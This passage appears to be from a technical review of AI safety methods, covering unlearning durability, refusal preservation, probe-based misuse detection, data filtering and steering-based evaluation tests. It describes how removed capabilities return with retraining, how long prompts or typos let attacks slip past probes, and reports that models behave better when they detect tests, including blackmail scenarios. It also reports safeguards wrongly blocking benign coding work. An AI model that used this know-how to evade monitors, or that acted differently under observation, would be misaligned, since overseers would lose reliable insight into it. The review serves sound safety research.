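Ordinary inoculation prompts did better on risky advice and about as well on the broader tests. The new token didn't prevent leaks either. Telling the model in ordinary words that it was in "quarantine mode" raised the two rates to 51% and 37%, and even "sandbox mode" raised them to 38% and 27%. Using six times as many documents made the results worse, and the same recipe had little effect on a model with 30 billion weights.

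Documents about a mode in which the AI relates everything to baking also lowered misalignment, though by less, so part of the effect did not depend on safety content. Simply learning that some behaviour belongs to a special mode may lead a model to keep what it learns in that mode separate.

### Removing a direction during fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning combines changes to directions and weights. It projects an unwanted direction out of the model's activations during training, but not afterwards. Paulo and colleagues cite work by Casademunt and others in which models trained this way learned the narrow task but showed less misaligned behaviour.

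If the model continues from the projection used earlier, h′ = (I − rrᵀ)h, the gradient that reaches h is (I − rrᵀ) times the gradient at h′, so it has no component along r. Training on the examples therefore doesn't push the earlier layers to write more along r. The developer doesn't need to know which examples are bad, but must have found the right direction. Training may still produce the behaviour in another way, as apparently happened when Wei and colleagues froze the safety-critical weights.

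### Subliminal learning

Fine-tuning on one model's outputs can pass a trait to another model even when the outputs contain no sign of that trait. Cloud and others named this subliminal learning in 2025. In their best-known example, a model told to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model fine-tuned on those numbers came to prefer owls.

This can happen when both models start from the same weights. Suppose the first model's weights differ from the second's by a small Δ, and let J be the derivatives of the output on some unrelated text with respect to the weights. The two outputs then differ by about JΔ. One step of training the second model to match the first changes its weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the learning rate. The component of this step along Δ is proportional to ΔᵀJᵀJΔ, the squared length of JΔ, which can't be negative. The second model therefore moves towards the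 first or stays where it is, whatever the text is about.

This holds for Δ as a whole, so a particular trait within it may not transfer. The argument fails if the two models have different starting weights. But where it applies, a filter that reads the text has nothing to detect. A developer who fine-tunes a model on text written by another model therefore has to check the other model's behaviour and whether the two share starting weights.

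## Tests of whether a removed capability returns with further training

In a relearning test, a developer tries to train a removed capability back into a model to find out how durable the removal is. The test matters most for models with public weights.

### How the test works

Researchers train several altered versions of a model further on the same text and measure the removed capability during training. Some report how many steps or tokens each version needs to match the unaltered model. Others stop after a fixed amount of training and compare the scores.

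Shilov and colleagues measured how much further training restored biology knowledge that they had tried to remove from models with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. They removed it either by filtering the data, weakly or strictly, or by SGTM, which confines biology to weights that the developer later deletes. For comparison, they applied an unlearning method called RMU to an unfiltered model. They then trained every model on equal amounts of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as the unfiltered model had before RMU. The RMU model needed 50 steps, which contained 13 million tokens of biology. The weakly filtered model needed 325 steps (85 million tokens), and the strictly filtered model and the SGTM model each needed 350 (92 million).

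The training corpus contained about 137 million tokens of biology (3.7% of 3.7 billion). The SGTM model needed further training on about two thirds as much biology, and the RMU model on less than a tenth as much.

General damage to a model can also slow relearning, and SGTM had slightly reduced general ability. To check this, Shilov and colleagues stopped training the filtered models early, when their loss on general text matched the SGTM model's, and then fine-tuned them. In the later stages of fine-tuning, the SGTM model recovered at the same rate as the weakly filtered one. General damage may therefore explain SGTM's small lead over weak filtering, but not its lead over RMU, because the weakly filtered model had no such damage and still took more than six times as long to relearn as the RMU model.

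Whether a test counts the steps to full recovery or measures recovery after a fixed number of steps can change the result. The SGTM model resisted relearning better than the strictly filtered one for the first 150 steps, but both had caught up with the unfiltered model by step 350. A 150-step test would have ranked SGTM first, whereas counting the steps to full recovery ranks the two equally.

### RMU, circuit breaking and tamper-resistant training

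Researchers developed the relearning test to judge methods that alter a finished model, and the best-known of these date from 2024. RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) is the method that Li and colleagues published with the WMDP test. It changes weights, but it defines its goal in terms of activations. At one chosen layer, it minimises

‖h_forget − c·u‖² + α‖h_retain − h_original‖²

averaged over tokens. Here u is a random direction of length 1, c sets how far to push, and α sets how much weight preservation gets. The first term moves activations on the forget set to a single arbitrary point. The second keeps activations on the retain set where they were.

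For example, let u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 10, so the target is (6, 8). One passage from the forget set gives the activation (7, 1), with a squared distance from the target of 1 + 49 = 50. Another gives (0, 5), with a squared distance of 36 + 9 = 45. If training succeeds, both activations end up near (6, 8), so the later layers receive nearly the same input for both passages.

Circuit breaking makes each activation perpendicular to its original direction, so (7, 1) might become (−1, 7) and (0, 5) might become (5, 0). This is meant to scramble the information a linear probe could have extracted from the original activations. O'Brien and colleagues trained LoRA adapters at six layers to do this in their models.

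Tamper-resistant training tries to make the change harder to reverse. The best-known version, TAR, repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the model on the forget set, measures how much of the capability returns, and adjusts the original so that the next copy recovers less. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it takes a lot of computation and is hard to get working. They also cite earlier studies in which it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent. They instead used latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's activations to bring out the unwanted behaviour and trains the model to behave well anyway. Adding it to circuit breaking made little difference overall.

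These early methods did so poorly that few people now propose them as the only safeguard for public weights. Some failed even when the new training data was unrelated to the removed subject. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the hazardous biology scores of the models trained on filtered data did not change.

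### Results side by side

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses the largest models in these tests. Its method, REX, moves hazardous knowledge into a removable part of an already trained model. The table lists REX with the other relearning results. The numbers for Roland and colleagues are compute ratios, where 1 means the model does as well on the removed topics as an ordinary model.

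| Source and model size | Further training | Finish line | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues, 254 million weights | Half biology, half other text | Loss of the unfiltered model | RMU 13M biology tokens, weak filter 85M, strict filter 92M, SGTM 92M |
| Rathi and Radford, 1.8 billion | Medical papers | Loss of the unfiltered model | Tokens needed, as a multiple of RMU: document filtering 1.5, loss masking 3, token removal 13 |
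| O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9 billion | WMDP biology forget set | 10,000 steps, 305M tokens | Filtered models still resistant, over ten times as long as circuit breaking |
| Roland and colleagues, 26 million | Stories on the removed topics | 75 steps, about 33,000 tokens per topic | GRAM 0.77 → 0.86, filtering 0.78 → 0.87, unlearning 0.84 → 0.98 |
| Jin and colleagues, 35 billion | Instructions without life sciences | 250M tokens | WMDP biology: REX 32.4% → 42.8%, RMU 44.1% → 78.3% |

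In each row, methods that kept the knowledge out of the final weights lasted longer than methods that altered the weights afterwards. This agreement across five groups is the best evidence in the table.

The rows can't be ranked against each other, however, because their token counts measure different things. Jin and colleagues' 250 million tokens are text with the life sciences taken out, while O'Brien and colleagues' 305 million are text about the subject that the filter removed, counted over two passes through the same documents. Shilov and colleagues' 92 million counts only the biology text, and the models also trained on an equal amount of other text.

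Step counts are even less comparable. Each step covered about 520,000 tokens in Shilov and colleagues' test of SGTM and about 30,000 in O'Brien and colleagues' test in *Deep Ignorance*. The *Deep Ignorance* test ran for about 29 times as many steps (10,000 versus 350) but used only about 1.7 times as many tokens.

The two token counts also measure different things. A model had fully recovered the knowledge after 92 million tokens, whereas 305 million is where O'Brien and colleagues stopped training. Their models might have resisted for longer, or might have recovered the knowledge sooner with better training settings. Rathi and Radford guarded against weak settings by picking, for each model, the learning rate that restored the knowledge fastest.

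The advantage of filtering whole documents varies widely between tests. Filtering lasted over ten times as long as circuit breaking in one test, about seven times as long as RMU in another, and only 1.5 times as long as RMU in a third. The third test concerned medicine, which is mentioned in passing in many kinds of documents, so a document filter presumably left the model with a good deal of medical knowledge to build on. Token removal did much better in that test. Rathi and Radford summarise its advantage over unlearning as tenfold, although their figure for the largest model is 13.

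GRAM stores each subject in a module that the developer can switch off. In the test on stories, its ratio rose by about as much as that of the filtered models. The comparison also included MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a model to spread its predictions as evenly as possible on the forget set. Before the further training, MaxEnt was 0.16 short of the ordinary model on the removed topics, and it regained 89% of this gap. GRAM regained 38% and filtering 41%. In larger GRAM models, with 800 million weights and about half a million tokens of further training per subject, most of MaxEnt's effect disappeared again, while GRAM resisted the further training about as well as filtering.

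### Two opposite trends with size

Roland and colleagues gave every model the same half a million tokens of further training and found that removal became more durable as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less further training to recover the removed capability, but they measured that training differently, dividing the number of tokens by the computation spent on the original training.

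A larger model can need more tokens to relearn a removed subject, even if they make up a smaller share of its original training. Suppose a small model trains on 1 billion tokens and needs 10 million to relearn a subject, while a large one trains on 100 billion and needs 200 million. The large model needs twenty times as many tokens, so a fixed number of retraining tokens restores less of its knowledge. But its 200 million tokens equal only 0.2% of its original training, compared with 1% for the small model.

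For someone deciding whether to release a model, the absolute amount of training needed to recover a capability matters more than the proportion. Rathi and Radford's comparison between methods is still useful, because it shows that RMU became less durable as models grew, and did so faster than any kind of filtering. The RMU models also started with a much higher loss on medical text than the filtered models, but most of that difference vanished almost as soon as fine-tuning began. A high loss right after unlearning is therefore a poor predictor of how long the effect will last.

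### REX

SGTM and GRAM require training from scratch. REX (Relocating into Removable EXperts) tries to create the same kind of separation in a finished model, provided that it is a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, in place of one large one. For every token, a router gives each expert a score, runs only the highest-scoring ones, and adds up their outputs:

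y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x), over the experts with the K highest scores

where gᵢ is the weight that expert Eᵢ gets. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one of the three models that Jin and colleagues used, has 256 of these experts in each of 40 layers and runs eight per token, plus one that is always on.

REX first adds eight new experts to each layer. To choose starting points for them, the software counts how often each original expert runs on the forget set, which is biology text, and on general text. REX copies the eight experts with the largest difference between the two rates. An expert that runs on 10% of biology tokens and 1% of general tokens has specialised in biology, so it ranks above one that runs on 30% and 28%, which is used often for both kinds of text. REX then scales down the originals it copied, which weakens the biology knowledge they hold. Setting them to zero would have badly damaged the model's general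 ability.

The next stage trains the experts and the router, and freezes everything else. Text from the forget set updates only the new experts. General text updates only the original ones, and the software sets the new experts' scores to minus infinity so that they can't run. This trains the original experts to process general text without the new ones. The original experts get no further training on biology, and they lose some of their biology knowledge.

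Two extra terms in the training loss teach the router to separate the two kinds of text.

- The mass loss sets a minimum for the share of weight that biology text gives to the new experts, and a maximum for general text. If the minimum were 60% and a batch gave them 45%, the penalty would be proportional to the missing 15 points. Above 60% there would be no penalty.
- The rank loss applies to general text. It compares the best score of any new expert with the eighth-best score among the original experts, and penalises the router unless the new expert is lower by a set margin. This term is necessary because an expert runs as soon as it enters the top eight, however little weight it gets.

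After this stage, the new experts received 65% to 76% of the weight on biology text, up from 17% to 27% at the start. The developer then deletes the new experts, which Jin and colleagues call excision, and applies a light round of RMU to clean up what remains. To do ordinary fine-tuning before release under REX, the developer puts the new experts back, fine-tunes the whole model, and deletes the new experts again. The developer can keep the full version for authorised users.

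The table shows biology scores on WMDP at each stage, including versions that leave out part of the procedure. Chance is 25%.

| Version | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| Excision only | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| RMU only | 41.6% | 33.3% | 48.5% |
| Excision and RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| RMU only, then fine-tuning | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |
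| Excision and RMU, then fine-tuning | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| Excision and RMU, fine-tuning with the experts attached, second excision | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |

After excision alone, Qwen kept 65% of its above-chance score and Gemma kept 84%. Some of the knowledge remained in the original experts, and some in weights that REX kept frozen while training the experts and the router, such as those in the attention layers. But the new experts clearly matter. When Jin and colleagues deleted them from Intern-S2, its score was 64.3%, but when they deleted the same number of randomly chosen original experts, it stayed at about 79%.

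Directly fine-tuning the cleaned model on data containing no life sciences returned the score almost exactly to its level after excision alone in Qwen (62.9% and 63.0%) and Intern-S2 (64.3% and 64.6%). Ordinary training therefore seems to have undone RMU's suppression but not the effect of excision. In Gemma, the cleanup partly survived.

The main result of 42.8% therefore depends on the developer fine-tuning with the new experts attached. Jin and colleagues attribute the benefit to the router, which sends anything related to biology to the new experts, so removing them also removes whatever the model has learned about it. Since the data contained so little biology, another explanation may be that the full model, at 80.8%, already works well and training has less damage to repair.

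A user who downloads the released model doesn't have those experts. The closest test of what that user would get is the direct fine-tuning that raised Qwen's score from 32.4% to 63.0%, although a model that the developer has already fine-tuned may behave differently. Training on biology itself would probably restore more.

REX still did better than the other unlearning methods. Jin and colleagues tested nine and excluded those that ruined the model's general ability. REX had the lowest score after fine-tuning in all six combinations of model and subject, beating the best alternative by 19.5 to 33.2 points in biology and 1.5 to 13.3 points in cybersecurity. On Qwen, RMU had the lowest biology score of the alternatives before fine-tuning, but it rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. NPO had the lowest of the alternatives' scores afterwards, at 76.0%, but it had removed very little to begin with, scoring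 76.4% before fine-tuning. These results come from single training runs.

REX reduces general knowledge more than RMU does. It lowered Qwen's MMLU score from 82.4% to 77.2%, while RMU left the score unchanged. Ten subjects in biology and health, which make up 15% of the questions, account for most of the drop.

Leaking the deleted experts would also be a security risk. Reattaching them to the Qwen model they had been removed from raised its score from 32.4% to 80.8% without any training, so anyone with the model and a leaked copy of the experts could restore the capability immediately.

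### Why absent knowledge lasts longer

As a simplified example, suppose a model's weights store 1,000 facts, which affect its answers only through a single number g, initially 1. Unlearning sets g to 0, and the model fails every question. Any later training that pushes g back towards 1 restores all 1,000 facts, including those the new training text never mentions. If the model had never learned the facts, training on ten of them would teach it only those ten.

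This would explain why fine-tuning on unrelated text can bring back suppressed knowledge, and why recovery after RMU begins so quickly. Wikipedia articles and general instructions don't contain the missing biology, so the models that recovered must still have had most of it. A real model has many such routes rather than one. O'Brien and colleagues note that little research has looked at what deep and shallow ignorance look like inside a network.

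Filtering a subject out of the training data doesn't prevent someone who has the missing text from teaching it to the model later. The filtered model still knows language and neighbouring subjects, and it can learn the missing material the same way it learned everything else. Shilov and colleagues' strictly filtered model recovered the capability fully. Roland and colleagues expect that more retraining than they tested would restore part of the capability even in filtered models.

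Such retraining takes little computation. O'Brien and colleagues' longest tests took about 17 hours on two H200 processors, and they say that 300 million tokens is not very much. Good text may be more expensive. The WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make, and they are only harmless stand-ins. But someone only has to pay this once, and they could share the text or the retrained model.

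Combining filtering with circuit breaking may slow relearning slightly, and it helped more clearly against other attacks. None of the combinations that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood further training together with a relevant passage in the prompt.

### Preserving refusals during fine-tuning

Further training can also erase behaviour the developer wants to keep. A few passes over harmless data can be enough to make a model stop refusing harmful requests. Because refusal is a behaviour the developer has added, the developer has to protect it from change rather than filter it out of the training data.

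Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, do this by constraining weights and activations together. Their argument starts from a layer that computes Wh. If fine-tuning changes the weights by ΔW and the layer's input by Δh, the result changes by approximately

W·Δh + ΔW·h

leaving out the product of the two changes. Constraining ΔW leaves the first term free, and constraining Δh leaves the second free for any prompt outside the set used for the constraint.

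The two terms are partly dependent, because for a given prompt the input to a layer changes only if weights in earlier layers change. Freezing every weight would therefore fix the activations too. The argument still applies because Peng and colleagues constrain only one matrix per layer, the one that carries the neurons' activity back to the residual stream, and only in the middle layers.

The constraint on weights uses the same kind of projection as the sycophancy example, but applies it to the update instead of the matrix. Suppose harmful prompts always give this matrix inputs along (1, 0), and a training step proposes a change with rows (0.3, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.1). Removing the part that acts on (1, 0) leaves rows (0, 0.5) and (0, 0.1). The update then doesn't change the matrix's output for harmful prompts, but can still change its output for other inputs. In practice, Peng and colleagues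 find the directions in which inputs from harmful prompts hardly vary, and allow changes only along those.

The activation-based method trains a sparse autoencoder and selects 100 features linked to refusals. During fine-tuning, it runs some harmful prompts through the model at every step and penalizes each feature's squared distance from its original value.

They tested the method by fine-tuning four models on three harmless tasks (judging sentiment, sorting news and solving grade-school maths problems), then counting how many answers to harmful prompts a classifier flagged as unsafe. The table shows averages across the three tasks, all recalculated from the individual results because two of the published averages don't match them.

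| Constraint | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2% | 52.2% | 64.8% | 48.7% |
| Activations only | 19.6% | 19.7% | 31.9% | 20.0% |
| Weights only | 14.5% | 17.1% | 19.2% | 17.0% |
| Both | 12.8% | 10.9% | 23.8% | 10.1% |

Either constraint alone prevents most of the damage, and the weight constraint does better than the activation constraint in all four models. Using both works best in three of them, though the gain is small in Llama-2. In Mistral, adding the activation constraint to the weight constraint makes the result worse. The claim that neither constraint is sufficient alone therefore seems too strong, but combining them usually helps. The combination also gives the highest average accuracy on the three tasks in all four models.

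The method was fairly robust to harmful training data. When half of the fine-tuning examples were harmful, 30.8% of Llama-2's answers were unsafe with the method, compared with 82.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues had a worse result when they froze the safety-critical weights, although the tests were different.

This works only if whoever runs the fine-tuning cooperates. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers could apply both constraints to every job, but someone who has downloaded the weights and wants harmful answers would leave the constraints out.

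## Evidence from deployed systems

A company that runs a model on its own machines can keep a safeguard running and measure it on real requests. This shows how much the safeguard costs to run and how often it interrupts people who are doing nothing wrong, which laboratory experiments can only estimate.

Deployment gives weaker evidence of how much harm a safeguard prevents. A company is unlikely to turn off the safeguard for half its users to create a control group. Harmful requests that get past the safeguard mostly go uncounted because nobody has labelled the traffic. The company also chooses which figures to publish.

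Most public evidence is about probes, which read a direction without changing it. Since steering often fails to correct what a probe detects, a deployed probe usually triggers another action, such as a refusal or a second check.

### How a probe reaches a verdict

The model computes activations for every token anyway, so a probe can reuse them at almost no cost. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest kind takes the activation xⱼ at each token j, from a layer in the middle of the model, and computes a score

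sⱼ = w·xⱼ + b

Here w is a direction and b is a constant, both learned from labelled prompts. The probe then pools the token scores into one score S for the whole prompt, for instance by averaging them, and flags the prompt if S exceeds a threshold τ.

The choice of pooling matters most for long prompts. Suppose a harmful passage has 100 tokens that each score 5, harmless text scores −1 per token, and the threshold τ is 0. With 100 harmless tokens around the passage, the average score is 2 and the probe flags the prompt. With 900 harmless tokens, the average is −0.4 and the probe misses it.

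Taking the highest token score instead of the average gives 5 in both cases, but it makes false alarms more likely in long prompts. If one harmless token in a million scored above the threshold at random, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would trigger the probe about 59% of the time.

A compromise is to average the scores over a short sliding window and take the highest average. With a window of ten tokens, a stray score of 6 among nine scores of −1 averages −0.3, while the harmful passage still averages 5. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected works this way, except that it also learns how much weight to give each token in the window.

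Lowering the threshold τ catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones. Kramár and colleagues chose τ by minimising a weighted sum of error rates, in which false alarms on ordinary requests counted ten times as much as missed attacks.

### Rare harms and false alarms

False alarms matter so much because harmful requests are rare. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, so a million requests include 100 harmful and 999,900 harmless ones. A probe that catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones would flag 90 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged requests would be harmful.

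Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the 100 harmful requests. A cascade avoids some of this trade-off by setting the probe's threshold low and having a larger classifier check whatever the probe flags. At a lower threshold, the probe might catch 98 of the 100 harmful requests and flag 5% of the harmless ones, or 49,995. If the larger classifier confirms 95% of the harmful requests it checks and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones, the cascade catches 93 harmful requests and raises 500 false alarms. The larger classifier runs on about 50,000 requests instead of a million.

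This is optimistic, because harmless requests that the probe wrongly flags are probably harder than average for the classifier too. Even so, five out of six flagged requests are harmless. That may be acceptable if the company blocks one answer, but not if it closes the user's account.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues trained probes on activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared them with language models prompted to do the same task. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts. The table shows false alarms on three kinds of harmless prompt and missed attacks on two kinds of harmful prompt.

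| Classifier | False alarms: ordinary coding | False alarms: security questions | False alarms: long prompts | Missed: short attacks | Missed: long attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 1.1% | 11.4% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.0% | 16.8% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.1% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 7.0% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% |
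| Selected probe (sliding window) | 0.7% | 6.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3% | 14.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

The averaging probe missed nearly every attack in long prompts, as expected from the dilution example. The attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token across the whole prompt, did little better. Training it on long prompts solved the problem but took 22 times the resources of training on short ones. The sliding window worked nearly as well without those extra resources.

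A probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model classifier. Google DeepMind's cascade uses the probe's classification when its score is very low or very high, and passes the uncertain cases to a language model. Passing 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either classifier alone. Another setting beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. Passing more than the best share of prompts to the language model made the results worse, which suggests that the probe is right about some prompts that the language model gets wrong. The error bars are wide, though, so the exact ranking of the methods is uncertain.

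Attacks in unfamiliar inputs remain difficult to detect. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation and 42% of those in an automated red-teaming test (an organised attempt to defeat the safeguard). Flash missed 14% and 21% respectively. At its 0.7% false-alarm rate on ordinary coding, the probe would also produce about 7,000 false alarms in the million-request example, so it could hardly be used alone to decide which requests to refuse.

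Google has put probes based on this work into user-facing Gemini products. The error rates come from test sets, some built from real traffic with personal details removed. These rates are useful for comparing designs, but they don't measure how the live system performs.

### Anthropic's probe and classifier

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) includes a measurement on live traffic. It describes a cascade that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe reads activations from every layer while the model writes its answer, so it can stop an answer partway through. Probes that read fewer layers did worse.

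Training such a probe is awkward because the labels apply to whole conversations. Two conversations may start identically and only later diverge, one into harmful detail and the other not. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% on the shared beginning, although nothing harmful has happened yet. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores over 16 tokens and weight the error at each position t by

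weight = exp(zₜ) / (sum of exp(z) over all positions)

where zₜ is the averaged score. If two positions score −3 and 2, they get weights of 0.7% and 99.3%. In a harmful conversation, the probe can give the innocent beginning a low score with almost no penalty. In a harmless one, a single confident alarm gets most of the weight, which is appropriate because one alarm is enough to block the answer.

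When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange. The final score is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

A probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −1 combine to 0.65, so the classifier weakens the probe's warning but doesn't cancel it. Combining the two helps because their errors overlap less than those of two ordinary classifiers.

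The company ran this cascade on Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025 in a shadow deployment, which normally means the system scores live requests without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the cascade flagged 0.05% for refusal. The table compares the cascade with earlier designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

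| System | Computation, relative to the first row | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

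The saving in computation is large and convincing. The gain in robustness is less certain, because the last figure comes from a single vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. The design in the row above would have produced an average of 1.7 vulnerabilities in that many attempts, so finding only one could easily be luck.

Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its original system in 2025. But the separate input and output classifiers in the table had a rate of only 0.073%, and both intermediate designs refused less often than the final one. The probe reduced the system's compute use, while most of the fall in refusals seems to have other causes.

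The refusal rate also doesn't measure how many refusals were correct. The rate is 500 refusals per million requests. If 1 request in 10,000 were harmful, at most 100 of those 500 refusals could be correct. Harmful requests that the cascade missed aren't counted in the rate.

### What false alarms cost users

Safeguards that have little effect on average can still hinder particular users. Anthropic offers one underlying model under two names, with stronger safeguards on Claude Fable and more permissive ones on Claude Mythos. Mythos therefore comes close to being the missing control group, at least for false alarms. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points out that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of coding agents. Anthropic attributed the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that triggered on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

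The comparison covers the whole set of safeguards, so it doesn't isolate the effect of probes. Still, 5.1 points is a noticeable loss for a programmer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models says the classifiers will keep blocking some benign uses "out of an abundance of caution". These classifiers cause fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but trigger more readily than those on Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a similar choice to widen the safety margin temporarily while the company works on false alarms.

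In November, Anthropic continued to offer two versions of its model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine can apply for the less restricted one. A company can offer both versions without training a second model because the safeguards are outside the weights.

### Typing errors and rounding errors

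Real users make typing mistakes, and David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) tested in *Latent Undertow* how these affect probes on Llama-3.1-8B that detect malicious prompts. A barely noticeable mistake rotated the activation at that token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, but the effect fell below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens.

A probe that reads only the last token of the message is vulnerable to mistakes near the end. With the false-alarm rate held at 1%, an average of 3.3 changed characters reduced the share of malicious prompts detected from 97.4% to 85.4%, so the probe missed more than five times as many. Averaging the activations over the last 16 tokens reduced the loss from 12 percentage points to 0.9. When mistakes ran through the whole message, averaging helped less, and the best pooling methods still lost about 3.8 points.

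David and colleagues also found a fix for probes that read a single position. They add a short fixed text after the user's message, in a separate branch that doesn't affect the answer, and read the activations there. This reduced the loss to 0.6 points, compared with 3.7 when they trained the probe on text with mistakes.

Changing the source of the prompts affected the probes more than typing mistakes did. On datasets left out of training, the probability that a probe ranked a malicious prompt above a harmless one fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the probe, even without typing mistakes. A developer who tests a probe only on prompts like its training data will badly overestimate how well it works.

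Rounding is a much smaller concern. The same model produces slightly different activations depending on how many requests the hardware processes together and how precisely it stores numbers. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained 768 probes on three models under one configuration and tested them under others. On identical prompts, only 0.076% of classifications changed, and accuracy never moved by more than 0.47 percentage points.

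Verdicts changed more often when probes read text that the model was generating. Rounding can change which of two nearly equally likely tokens the model picks, and the text then continues differently. When the generated tokens differed, 12.9% of verdicts changed, but the rate stayed at 0.12% to 0.15% when they matched. Many of the changes that followed differing tokens may have been correct, because the probes were reading different text. Khatri's probes classified film reviews and spam, and the rate might be different for a misuse probe with a very high threshold.

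### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Less public detail is available about interventions on data, a gap O'Brien and colleagues had already noted in 2025. Reflection AI's data filters for Beam did not target particular dangerous skills.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, has published a comparison with and without security data in training. According to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Kimi K3.1 Pro is a version of Kimi K3 with much more training after the main stage. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, writes that the model's hacking ability rose steadily during this later training. The company traced the rise to security material in the midtraining data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept general coding tasks.

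Moonshot measured the effect of the removals on an in-house test of exploiting recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that a version trained without the removals solved 90.5% of the tasks, compared with 81% for the released K3.1 Pro and 33.3% for Kimi K3.

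The later training therefore added 57.2 points when the security material was present, and removing that material reduced the gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth. Scores near 100% have little room to rise, so the failure rate is also useful; it doubled from 9.5% to 19% when the material was removed. By either measure, the released model is far better at hacking than its predecessor.

The effect may have been so limited for several reasons, which the comparison can't separate. The filter may have missed relevant material. K3.1 Pro also started from K3's weights, so removing data from the later training couldn't erase knowledge already in those weights. Much of the hacking skill may also come from ordinary programming, since learning to understand a program well enough to repair it teaches a good deal about how to break it. That would make hacking harder to filter out than the precise biology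 facts in *Deep Ignorance*.

Moonshot's stated aim was also modest. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company as saying it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". On Moonshot's test, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, so the removals put K3.1 Pro below a rival it would otherwise have beaten. This relative standard makes sense for someone worried about what freely available models add to the total risk, but it would permit a very capable hacking model as long as another one was already available.

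### Steering as a testing instrument

Anthropic uses steering to test its models before release. A model that recognises that it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so researchers look for directions that represent "this is a test", suppress them and check whether the behaviour gets worse.

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 included this kind of experiment. According to the commentary *Anthropic Published Yudkowsky’s Case*, suppressing the directions increased misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with human misuse and harmful system prompts. The obvious reading is that the model had behaved well partly because it detected a possible test.

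A replication weakens that reading. gentic.news reports that when researchers repeated the method on a scenario in which a model can resort to blackmail, control vectors changed the behaviour as much as the vectors designed to represent test awareness. As with the shuffled labels in the tool-call experiments by Bonás and colleagues, adding a vector may itself have disturbed the model, whatever the vector represented.

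These methods continued to appear in later system cards. For the April 2026 card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic looked for test awareness that the model did not put into words and then suppressed it, according to Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*. The card also covered directions for emotions. *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary, says that steering towards positive emotions increased destructive actions and steering towards negative ones reduced them. These effects are hard to guess from the directions' names, which is a good reason to test what a vector does before using it as a safeguard.

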